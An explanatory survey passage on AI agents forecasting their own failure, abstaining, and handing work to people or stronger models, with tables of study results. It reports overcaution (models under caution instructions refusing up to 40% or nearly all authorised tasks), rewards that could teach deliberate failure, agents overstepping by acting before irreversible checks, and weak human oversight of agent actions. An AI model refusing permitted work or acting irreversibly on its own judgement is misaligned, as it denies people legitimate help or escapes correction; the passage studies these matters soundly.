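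### The price of caution

The easiest way to make an agent abstain more often is to instruct it to do so. Liu and colleagues reran their test on three models with an added instruction to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't.

| Model | Added instruction | Carried out correctly | Declined correctly | Both right | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
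| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| | Yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| | Yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| | Yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

With the instruction, the two models that had rarely abstained improved a lot, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the best result achieved without it. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious and got worse overall, because it now abstained on two in five of the tasks it should have carried out.

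To separate better judgement from mere caution, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the rate at which the agent abstains on tasks it should decline, and $F$ is the rate at which it abstains on tasks it should carry out. The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. An agent with $H$ at 84% and $F$ at 16% has a $d'$ of about 2. An agent with $H$ at 98% and $F$ at 50% is far more cautious, but its $d'$ is about the same because it is no better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

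The added instruction raised $d'$ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these models did become better at recognising which tasks should not be carried out. $d'$ barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, from 1.73 to 1.77. The instruction was written with knowledge of the kinds of problem in the test, so it might help less with problems nobody had anticipated.

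Chen and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tuned the software around their agent only to handle blocked tasks correctly. On the command-line tasks used for tuning, the share handled correctly rose from 45% to 94%. But on new shop tasks, the agent still handled only 8 of 32 blocked ones correctly, and its successes on feasible tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9. When they also tuned for completing feasible tasks, the agent completed 19 of 32 feasible shop tasks with no needless abstentions and handled 10 of 32 blocked ones correctly. Tuning for abstention alone may also harm performance in ways other than needless refusals. On feasible command-line tasks outside the tuning set, the version tuned only for abstention abstained needlessly just 4.4% of the time, but its success rate was 8 percentage points lower than that of the version tuned for both goals.

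Yeke and colleagues reported the biggest improvement from prompting. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 18.2% of a sample of 1,000 instructions at first, and 93.6% when the prompt included an explicit abstention policy and some examples. Abstaining was correct for every instruction in that sample, so the result can't show whether the planner would still carry out ordinary requests.

When Hou and colleagues told the robot controller π0-FAST to check the premises of each task, it completed the original task under an altered instruction 20.8 percentage points less often, but its success with valid instructions also fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the reductions were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The extra text seems to have disrupted these two controllers in general, and in tests made up only of impossible tasks, much of that disruption would have looked like caution.

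## Can an agent learn to predict its own failure, and how far?

Most of the agents described so far estimated their chances without practice. Feedback or training might improve their estimates, but even an agent that knew its exact chance of success on a task couldn't tell in advance which attempts would succeed.

### The ceiling on advance prediction

For the agent that solved one programming task nine times in ten and another once in ten, even an estimator that used both true rates had a pooled AUROC of only 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Nine tenths of the successes come from the easy task and nine tenths of the failures from the hard one, so the forecasts rank the pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.18, both come from the same task and the forecasts tie, which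 adds 0.09 and brings the AUROC to 0.90.

If the success rates are 70% and 30%, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. A perfect check after the attempt has an AUROC of 1 in both cases.

No forecast can rank outcomes better than their true probabilities do, a theorem restated in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026). The highest possible AUROC therefore depends on how spread out those probabilities are. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people with exactly known risks of an event such as a stroke. The AUROC of these perfect risk scores was 0.67 when most people had a medium risk, 0.83 when risks ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most risks were near one extreme or the other.

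Chance limits how well an agent can predict its own failure, but that ceiling seems to be well above what real agents' forecasts reach. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed tau2-bench, a set of tool-use tasks from areas such as retail and telecom, with about four attempts per task. Ranking each run by the agent's failure rate on that task gave an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the model and setting. This overestimates the ceiling because the rate includes the run being ranked. Using only the other runs gave 0.75 to 0.90, which underestimates it because three runs give only a rough idea of the true rate. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, the best forecast reached 0.64. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a statistical model by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.84 on unseen coding tasks, using only features of the tasks.

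Even when a forecast can do no better than estimate the success rate, it can be more useful than knowing for certain whether one attempt succeeded. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether a model would solve a maths problem at least once in 64 tries. A model that solves a problem a fifth of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64. For Qwen3-8B, knowing whether one sampled answer was right gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while a simple predictor that estimated the success rate from the model's internal activity had an error of 0.013.

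### Learning from wins and losses

Barkan and colleagues, whose coding agents rated their progress after every tool call, also tested whether models learn from their results within a single conversation. A model played a contractor offered nine Python tasks, one at a time. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed all the tests and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

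The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model tested at the time had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built one sequence for each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. The choice of tasks also left little randomness in the outcomes, so the highest possible AUROC was close to 1.

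The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, but their AUROC barely rose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, but got no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 ranked the tasks slightly better with experience but kept accepting nearly as many, and its profit stayed around zero. Every model still predicted success on more than half of the contracts.

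A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of success on four fifths of the solvable contracts and three tenths of the unsolvable ones, and an 80% chance on all the others. Its AUROC is 0.75. If it accepts every contract with an estimate above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing on average. If it keeps the same estimates but accepts only the contracts at 95%, it earns 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 dollars per contract offered.

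Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success. If success earns $1 and failure loses $1, a model that estimates an 80% chance of success has an expected gain of 60 cents by its own estimate, so accepting makes sense. If its true chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average, but the mistake is in its estimate rather than its decision.

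To test this, the researchers grouped the decisions by how much money the model had won or lost so far. In each group, they found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also show how much a model minds losing. At a cut-off of 0.8, it is indifferent between accepting and declining when

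$$0.8 \times \text{value of a gain} = 0.2 \times \text{cost of a loss},$$

so a lost dollar matters four times as much to it as a dollar gained. All the models weighed losses more heavily than gains. This is why a small fall in confidence could make them turn down many more contracts.

This is a fairly weak test of rationality. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 is consistent with preferring more money to less, so the result mainly shows that the models followed a cut-off. They also wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. A contractor told to maximise profit has no reason to give a lost dollar more weight than a gained one. The models' caution still helped, because it partly offset their inflated estimates.

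### Rewarding honest confidence

Feedback in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Hathidara instead trained the model itself, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The agent played ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world. At each step it chose an action from a list and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

Each of the 120 rounds of training used four tasks, with six attempts at each. When an attempt ended, the game determined whether it had succeeded ($Y = 1$) or failed ($Y = 0$). Every confidence $c$ stated during that attempt then earned the reward

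$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

This reward is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so it also favors honest reporting. If the true chance of success at that point is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$. An agent with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.84 if it reports 20%, 0.75 if it reports 50% and 0.35 if it reports 90%. If the reward were one minus the absolute difference between $c$ and $Y$, the same agent would do best by reporting 0%.

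Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that a score that adds up such rewards over all steps is highest only when every estimate equals the true chance given what has happened so far. Scoring only the average confidence over an attempt would be weaker, because an agent that said 20% and then 80% would get the same score as one that said 50% twice.

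The agent may learn to fail on purpose, since certain failure is easy to predict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) analysed this risk in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for models that give a single answer and then a confidence. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. If a model has probability $p$ of being correct and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so an answer more likely to be correct always earns a higher expected reward. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, such an answer can earn less. A model with an even chance of being correct that reports this honestly has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while one that gives a certainly wrong answer and reports zero confidence gets 0.

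On one set of trivia-style questions, this reward cut the calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost unchanged (62% against 63%). Hathidara also kept a reward for success alongside the reward for confidence, and the trained agents completed 19% to 20% of their attempts, about the same as before training.

### What the ALFWorld agent learned

Hathidara trained four versions, which differed in extra terms meant to keep the confidences from bunching together or to balance successes against failures. The AUROC of the confidence stated at the first step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent had chosen its first action by then but hadn't seen the result, so this confidence is almost a pure forecast. A control version, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for how accurate that confidence was, reached only 0.568.

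The expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that drop came from learning the base rate. About one attempt in five succeeded, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only about one step in eighteen belonged to a successful attempt. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, and the trained versions averaged 8% to 16%. An agent whose confidence always equaled the success rate for steps would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained versions' Brier scores were in the same range.

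Some of the remaining calibration error probably comes from the reward. One version earned a bonus of $0.4c(1-c)$, which is largest when the stated confidence $c$ is 50%. This bonus shifts the best confidence to state from $p$ to $(p + 0.2)/1.4$. An agent that learned this perfectly would state an average confidence of about 18% over all steps, and this version averaged 16%.

The clearest practical gain was in identifying promising early steps. After training, 56% to 66% of the highest tenth of confidence scores from the first three steps came from successful attempts, up from 49% before. But training didn't make it easier to choose which tasks to attempt. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it would have succeeded 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 36% before training.

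### Recognising hard tasks or failing attempts?

An agent's AUROC can be high because it recognises easy tasks, because it notices that the current attempt is going well, or just because its confidence falls as the attempt gets longer. Long attempts in ALFWorld usually fail, so a counter that lowers its score by one at each step has an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps. This is higher than the AUROC of the untrained agent (0.740) and all four trained versions (0.742 to 0.799). At the first step, the counter's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

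Hathidara separated these sources by restricting which confidences could be compared.

| What is compared | What the score can reflect | Untrained | Trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first three steps | Mostly task difficulty and the attempt's progress | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | Task difficulty | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Mostly the attempt's progress | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
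| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | The attempt's progress only | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The gain came from ranking different tasks. Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the training by whether, in the first three steps, it improved comparisons between attempts at the same task, and no version met that test. But only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures for a given version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

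Before training, the agent already ranked tasks well once it had seen the results of its first actions. Training mainly enabled it to do this at the first step. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most likely output, it gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the start of all 64 tasks tested.

The way the training compares attempts helps to explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the ones with lower confidence get more reward, so the agent learns to be less confident about that task from the start. If some succeed and others fail, the opening scene is the same for all six, so the best the agent can do at the start is state its average chance of success, unless its choice of first action already makes a difference. Only evidence from the attempt itself can improve the prediction beyond that.

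That evidence may come late. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained separate programs to predict failure from a coding agent's run so far. For three Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, across 67,074 runs. In another collection with 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The failures of stronger agents may be harder to predict, though the models also differed in other ways. Reading the agent's internal activity over the first ten turns barely helped for two further models, where the AUROC averaged about 0.51.

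### A possible exception, and how far the results reach

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, Hathidara found that training did raise the within-task AUROC, by 0.265 at the first step (95% interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps. The gain disappeared when all steps were included.

This is weak evidence that the agent had learned to foresee which attempts would fail. Over the first three steps, the trained agent's within-task AUROC was at chance level (0.506), and the untrained agent's had been slightly lower. Since every attempt at a task begins with the same scene, a real gain at the first step would have to come from the action chosen there. Hathidara also couldn't determine whether the gain came from the reward for accurate confidence or from the agent omitting its confidence less often. The same training raised the agent's success rate from 15% to 26%.

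Results from recorded runs look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Training on such runs raised the AUROC from near chance to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better in ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86), though not in WebShop (0.80). Even before training, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words predicted success in ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for its stated confidence. Training may therefore have partly taught the model to report something that its computations already reflected.

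The live experiments provide little evidence about larger models. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance, and too few tasks had mixed outcomes to test foresight within them. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, so there were almost no successes to predict. Each live version was also trained only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to luck in training.

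Text games also make the training unusually easy to set up. An ALFWorld attempt lasts at most 30 steps, the agent picks from a list of allowed actions, and the game determines whether the attempt succeeded. A coding agent may work for hours, and the tests can mislabel its patches. If faulty patches pass, this kind of training would teach the agent to predict whether its work will pass the tests rather than whether it will be correct.

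## Which judgement should decide when to hand over?

Whether an agent should attempt a task or hand it to a person depends on its chance of success, how much harm a failure would do, when that harm would occur, and how likely someone is to notice the failure.

### Comparing the costs

The costs below can be in any common unit, such as dollars or minutes, and the values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
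|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the agent succeeds | varies |
| $h$ | Cost of a person doing the task | 10 |
| $c$ | Cost of an attempt by the agent | 1 |
| $I$ | Harm that a failed attempt does at once | 0 or 25 |
| $U$ | Harm of a failure that someone accepts as a success | 40 |
| $s$ | Share of failures that a check afterwards catches | 0.8 |
| $f$ | Share of successes that the check wrongly rejects (false alarms) | 0.1 |

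Handing the task over costs $h$, and attempting it always costs $c$. If the attempt fails, it does harm $I$ straight away. The check then catches the failure with probability $s$, and a person does the task for $h$. Otherwise someone accepts the bad result, which costs $U$. If the attempt succeeds, the check still rejects it with probability $f$, and a person needlessly does the task again. The agent should therefore attempt the task when

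$$c + (1-p)\,[\,I + sh + (1-s)U\,] + p f h < h.$$

Let $F$ stand for the part in square brackets, the average cost of a failure. As long as $F$ is larger than $fh$, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c + F - h}{F - fh}.$$

With the example values and no immediate harm, $F$ is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16, and the threshold is 7/15, or about 0.47. The same method gives the other thresholds.

| Immediate harm | No check | Check with $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ | Perfect check |
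|---|---|---|---|
| $I = 0$ | 0.775 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| $I = 25$ | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

A perfect check lowers the threshold to $c/h$ when a failure does no immediate harm, so the agent should attempt almost any task. If a failure immediately does 25 units of harm, the same check lowers the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.74, because the check comes after the harm.

The rule assumes that the agent makes a single attempt, that the check is free and that a failed attempt doesn't make the task harder for the person who takes over. It also assumes that the person always succeeds, which favours handing over. If people failed one time in ten and nobody noticed, the expected cost of handing over would be 14 (10 + 0.1 × 40), and the threshold would fall from 0.47 to 0.35.

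### An agent that is far too confident

In Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average but solved 22% of the tasks. Under the rule, an agent this confident would attempt every task. With the ordinary check and no immediate harm, the expected cost per task would be 2.15 based on its forecast but 13.7 based on its actual success rate, compared with 10 for handing over. If each failure also caused immediate harm of $I = 25$, the true cost would rise to 33.2.

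A perfect check would make the same overconfidence harmless for reversible work. The true cost would be 8.8 per task, so the agent would be right to attempt tasks with a 22% success rate, even though its forecast was far too high.

Correcting the forecast to 22% for every task would avoid the losses with the ordinary check, but only because the agent would hand over every task. To do better, the agent has to tell which tasks it is likely to complete. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success on a fifth of the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest, which averages 22%. If it could recognise the first group and attempt only those tasks, the average cost would be 8.7.

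A supervisor could ignore the agent's forecast and estimate $p$ from experience, but people learn slowly too. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each kind of task. Participants changed their beliefs about that accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as probability theory prescribes. Each 10 points of extra confidence in the AI on one kind of task also raised their starting estimate for the next kind by 3 to 4 points. Their decisions to rely on the AI followed these beliefs.

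Better self-prediction has safety benefits, but it would also help a misused or misaligned agent choose the harmful actions most likely to succeed.

### How the right moment depends on the task

When work takes few resources, can be undone and has a good check, such as a proof that Lean can test, the decision to hand over should be based on the judgement made after the attempt, because a failed attempt wastes little.

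The forecast matters more when attempts are expensive. If an attempt costs 8 instead of 1, the threshold with the ordinary check rises from 0.47 to 0.93, and checking afterwards can't recover the money. A judgement during the attempt can save what the agent hasn't yet spent, though it may also stop a run that would have succeeded.

If nobody can check the result, the decision depends on the forecast alone, and the example threshold is 0.775. Without known outcomes, nobody can find out whether the agent's forecasts of 0.8 are well calibrated. It is usually better to hand such work over, or to change the task so that part of the result can be tested. The next best option is an estimate calibrated on similar tasks with known outcomes, but its calibration may not hold for the new task.

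When a physical failure develops gradually, it is better to judge during the attempt. Suppose $I$ is 25 and an alarm stops half of the failing runs before they do any harm, and a person then does the task. The average cost of a failing run falls from 41 to 25.5, and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67, a bigger improvement than a perfect check at the end would bring. If the alarm also interrupts 16% of good runs, as one version of FIPER did, the threshold is 0.72. But if the alarm comes only after the glass has fallen, $I$ stays at 25.

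When the harm comes from a single irreversible step, such as a payment, the agent can do everything up to that step and then judge again.

### A fresh judgement before each irreversible action

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a payment task correctly, and a wrong payment does 25 units of harm. The threshold for going ahead is 80%, so an agent that relied only on the forecast would hand the task over, at a loss of 10. If it went ahead without checking again, it would lose 18 on average.

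Now suppose the preparation costs 1 and changes nothing, and it reveals how promising the case is. In 60% of cases the chance of success turns out to be 95%, and in the other 40% it is 7.5%, which still averages 60%. The agent pays in the good cases and hands over in the bad ones. The average cost is

$$1 + 0.6 \times (0.05 \times 41 + 0.95 \times 1) + 0.4 \times 10 = 6.8.$$

So the agent should start even though its forecast is too low to justify the payment. It should use the initial forecast to decide whether the preparation is worthwhile, and the later judgement to decide whether to pay. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this kind of trade-off, in which a language-model agent must decide when to stop gathering information and commit to an answer.

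The later judgement must come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks a person after an irreversible step, it is only notifying them. The agents that cancelled a flight before reading the conditions for the new booking made this mistake.

Facts can also change while the agent prepares. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes software that records the version of each relevant fact when a computation starts and rereads them just before the agent acts. The software always repeats the authorisation and safety checks for payments, control of industrial devices and changes to account permissions, even if an earlier result still seems valid.

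Sources disagree on whether to check reversible actions as well. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, but accepts logging and a later check for low-risk navigation. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) checks every action that changes something, because there may be no way to undo a mistake. Each check also tests whether the previous action worked. For example, if an agent is about to type into a form and the check finds that the form isn't open, the last click failed. No action follows the final one, so its outcome needs a separate check.

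With frequent checks, even rare false alarms add up over a long run. This is a reason to save the checks that take the most time and effort, especially those that involve a person, for actions that can do lasting harm.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) accepts some needless refusals in exchange for fewer silent failures, its term for actions that go through but have the wrong effect. The guard it describes lets through as many correct actions as possible while keeping silent failures below a set share of the actions it allows. The argument is that people can recover from a needless refusal. That is usually true of a payment that can wait an hour, but not of an urgent warning, where the delay may do the harm.

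### Supervisors and checkpoints in tests

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested judgements made just before irreversible actions in the simulated back office of an online shop. A supervising model saw each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and final report of completion before it took effect. It could replace one action in each run, without knowing whether the run would fail. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action, so that lucky recoveries didn't count in the supervisor's favour.

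The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. On the failing runs, the five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They intervened in one to eight of the 25 good runs, but did almost no damage because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

These results are strong, but the runs were easier to tell apart than many real ones would be because Canale and Soulis excluded borderline cases. They kept only failures that rarely succeeded when replayed and successes that nearly always did. The supervision also took a lot of work, averaging 17 decisions per run.

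A model that could explain a failure afterwards wasn't always as good at preventing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole of a failed run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points. When it supervised the same runs live, it raised the rate by 31 points. It often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two roles. A model chosen because it reviews finished work well should therefore be tested on live supervision before it is given that role.

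A checkpoint can also use fixed conditions instead of a general judgement. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) put software between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the software checks that the required details are present, that the system is in the state the agent assumes, and that the user has authorised the action. A separate model checks authorisation by reading the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. If a manager asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus, the software blocks the payment until the agent knows which Sarah, how much and why.

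Seven models were tested on 120 scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had supplied everything needed. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous actions blocked, and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Written instruction only | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
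| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Across all seven models, the checkpoints blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let the agents complete 75% to 92% of authorised tasks. A written instruction to be careful had much less predictable effects. It made GPT-4o refuse or delay nearly every authorised task, while GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more of them than before.

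The comparison somewhat favours the checkpoints, because the researchers built the hazardous scenarios around the same missing details, unverified states and missing approvals that the software checks for. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one moves the second figure by about four percentage points. This kind of checkpoint also doesn't estimate the chance of success. It can stop a payment that nobody approved, but it would let through an approved payment based on a wrong calculation.

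### Robots that ask for help

Handing over the whole task is often unnecessary, because the agent may need only a short answer from a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system that works this way. A language model lists possible next steps for a robot and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction, which is also used to set alarm thresholds for failure detectors, sets the probability above which an option stays on the list. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks for help if there are several. For example, if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

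In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, some of which the researchers had hidden from it. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of its steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method that chose the right plan equally often asked at 72% of steps. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than such alternatives.

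The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever they choose. The second assumption fails fairly often. In a kitchen test, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot samples ten possible movement plans and uses a world model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. The robot acts if one result remains plausible, asks a question if several do, and has a person steer it if only "none of the above" remains. It then learns from the person's corrections.

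A person was needed for 6% of each run's steps when the robot placed a cup in a bin and 5% when it inserted a block. The figures were 10% and 6% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will, and 16% and 26% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. Disagreement is a poor reason to ask for help when every movement the copies propose would work.

These rates count a question as one step, which understates the human's effort if reading and answering it takes longer than one step of steering. But they also leave out the effort of watching the robot, which the new method doesn't require. The statistical guarantee holds only if the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate, so a world model that makes failed grasps look like successes could still lead the robot to act when it should ask.

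### Agents that may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether language-model agents quit when they are allowed to. They ran 12 models (one counted twice, with and without extended reasoning) through 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. Some agents could quit at any time. Others also had a list of situations in which they must quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harm from any available action. In one task, the agent had to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent without the list noticed this but sent the money to the first address, while an agent with the list stopped and asked.

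Another language model scored safety from 0 (likely severe harm) to 3 (almost no risk). Permission alone raised the average score by 0.17, and the list raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness, also scored from 0 to 3, fell by only 0.03 on average with the list. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks.

The average loss in helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety and lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained about 0.15 points of safety and became slightly more helpful, though most of them rarely quit. GPT-4o lost 0.31 points of helpfulness, more than a quarter of its original score.

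The list is still an easy improvement for tasks like these, where quitting is often right. The experiment can't show how often the same agents would abandon clear, safe tasks. It measured the benefit of avoiding the rule's $I$ and $U$, but only part of the loss from handing over work that the agent would have done well.

### Choosing a model in advance or escalating afterwards

The same decision arises when an agent can hand over to a stronger, more expensive model instead of a person. Routing means choosing the model before any model answers. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model only if the answer looks weak. Here $c$ is the price of the cheap model and $h$ the price of the strong one.

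Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per question, the strong one costs 10 and always succeeds, and the cheap one can handle half of the questions. With perfect forecasts, routing costs 5.5 per question on average. A cascade with a perfect check costs 6, because it runs the cheap model on every question. If the cheap model costs 5, routing costs 7.5 and the cascade costs 10, as much as always using the strong model. Escalation therefore works well when first attempts are cheap, but forecasting saves more as they get more expensive.

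Real forecasts are less accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity before the model answers and estimates the chance that the answer will be right. In one test on maths problems, routing with these estimates matched the 91.2% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting and cost 17% less. On a set of school maths problems, the cheapest routing setting reported reached 94.1%. A router with perfect forecasts of which models would succeed would have reached 97.8% at a slightly lower cost.

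A cascade depends on the quality of its check in the same way. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) derives a formula that links the gain from escalating to the AUROC of the scores that trigger it. If the scores can't separate good answers from bad ones, the system wastes calls to the strong model on redoing good answers and lets bad ones through.

Each method also has a limitation that the other lacks. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) explains that a router can choose among many models but can't switch models after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade can switch but must try models in a fixed order. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) combines the two methods by sorting questions into groups, sending each group to a suitable model, and then escalating individual answers that score badly. The forecast only has to identify the kinds of question that a model handles poorly, and the later check deals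 with individual failures. This division also suits agents, which are better at predicting which tasks are hard than which attempts will fail.

### The cost of false alarms to reviewers

The rule counts a false alarm as one wasted human effort, $fh$, but frequent false alarms can also make people worse at catching real failures. Suppose an organisation uses the checkpoints that gave GPT-4o the figures in the table above, and one action in a hundred is hazardous. Out of 1,000 actions, the software would stop nine of the ten hazardous ones. If every authorised task that GPT-4o failed to complete was a needless stop, the software would also stop about 82 of the 990 safe actions. Only about one stop in ten would be justified, and reviewers would soon expect each stop to be a false alarm.

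Something like this has happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

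Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is very large. The company has now made automatic checking the default.

These figures affect the deferral rule because $s$ depends on the reviewer's attention. With no immediate harm, the threshold was 0.47 when the check caught 80% of failures. It rises to 0.67 if tired reviewers catch half, and to 0.77 if they catch only 13.6%, which is almost the same as with no check. A company that relies on human review but overloads its reviewers may therefore let its agents attempt far too many tasks.

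One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action and recommends deciding when they should step in based on how risky and reversible the action is. Approval requirements could then relax as an agent proves reliable.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate those points for work that can be redone. Their program places confirmations to minimise the total expected time, given the agent's chance of success at each step, the time a person needs to confirm a result or find an error, and the time the agent needs to redo the work. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this method took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. It doesn't account for irreversible harm, so a payment would still need its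 own check, however reliable the agent had been.

It also helps if a stopped action doesn't hold up everything else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval. When the answer comes, the software should recheck the dependent actions against current information before carrying them out. A delay then disrupts less work, which removes one of the pressures on organisations to cut back on human review.
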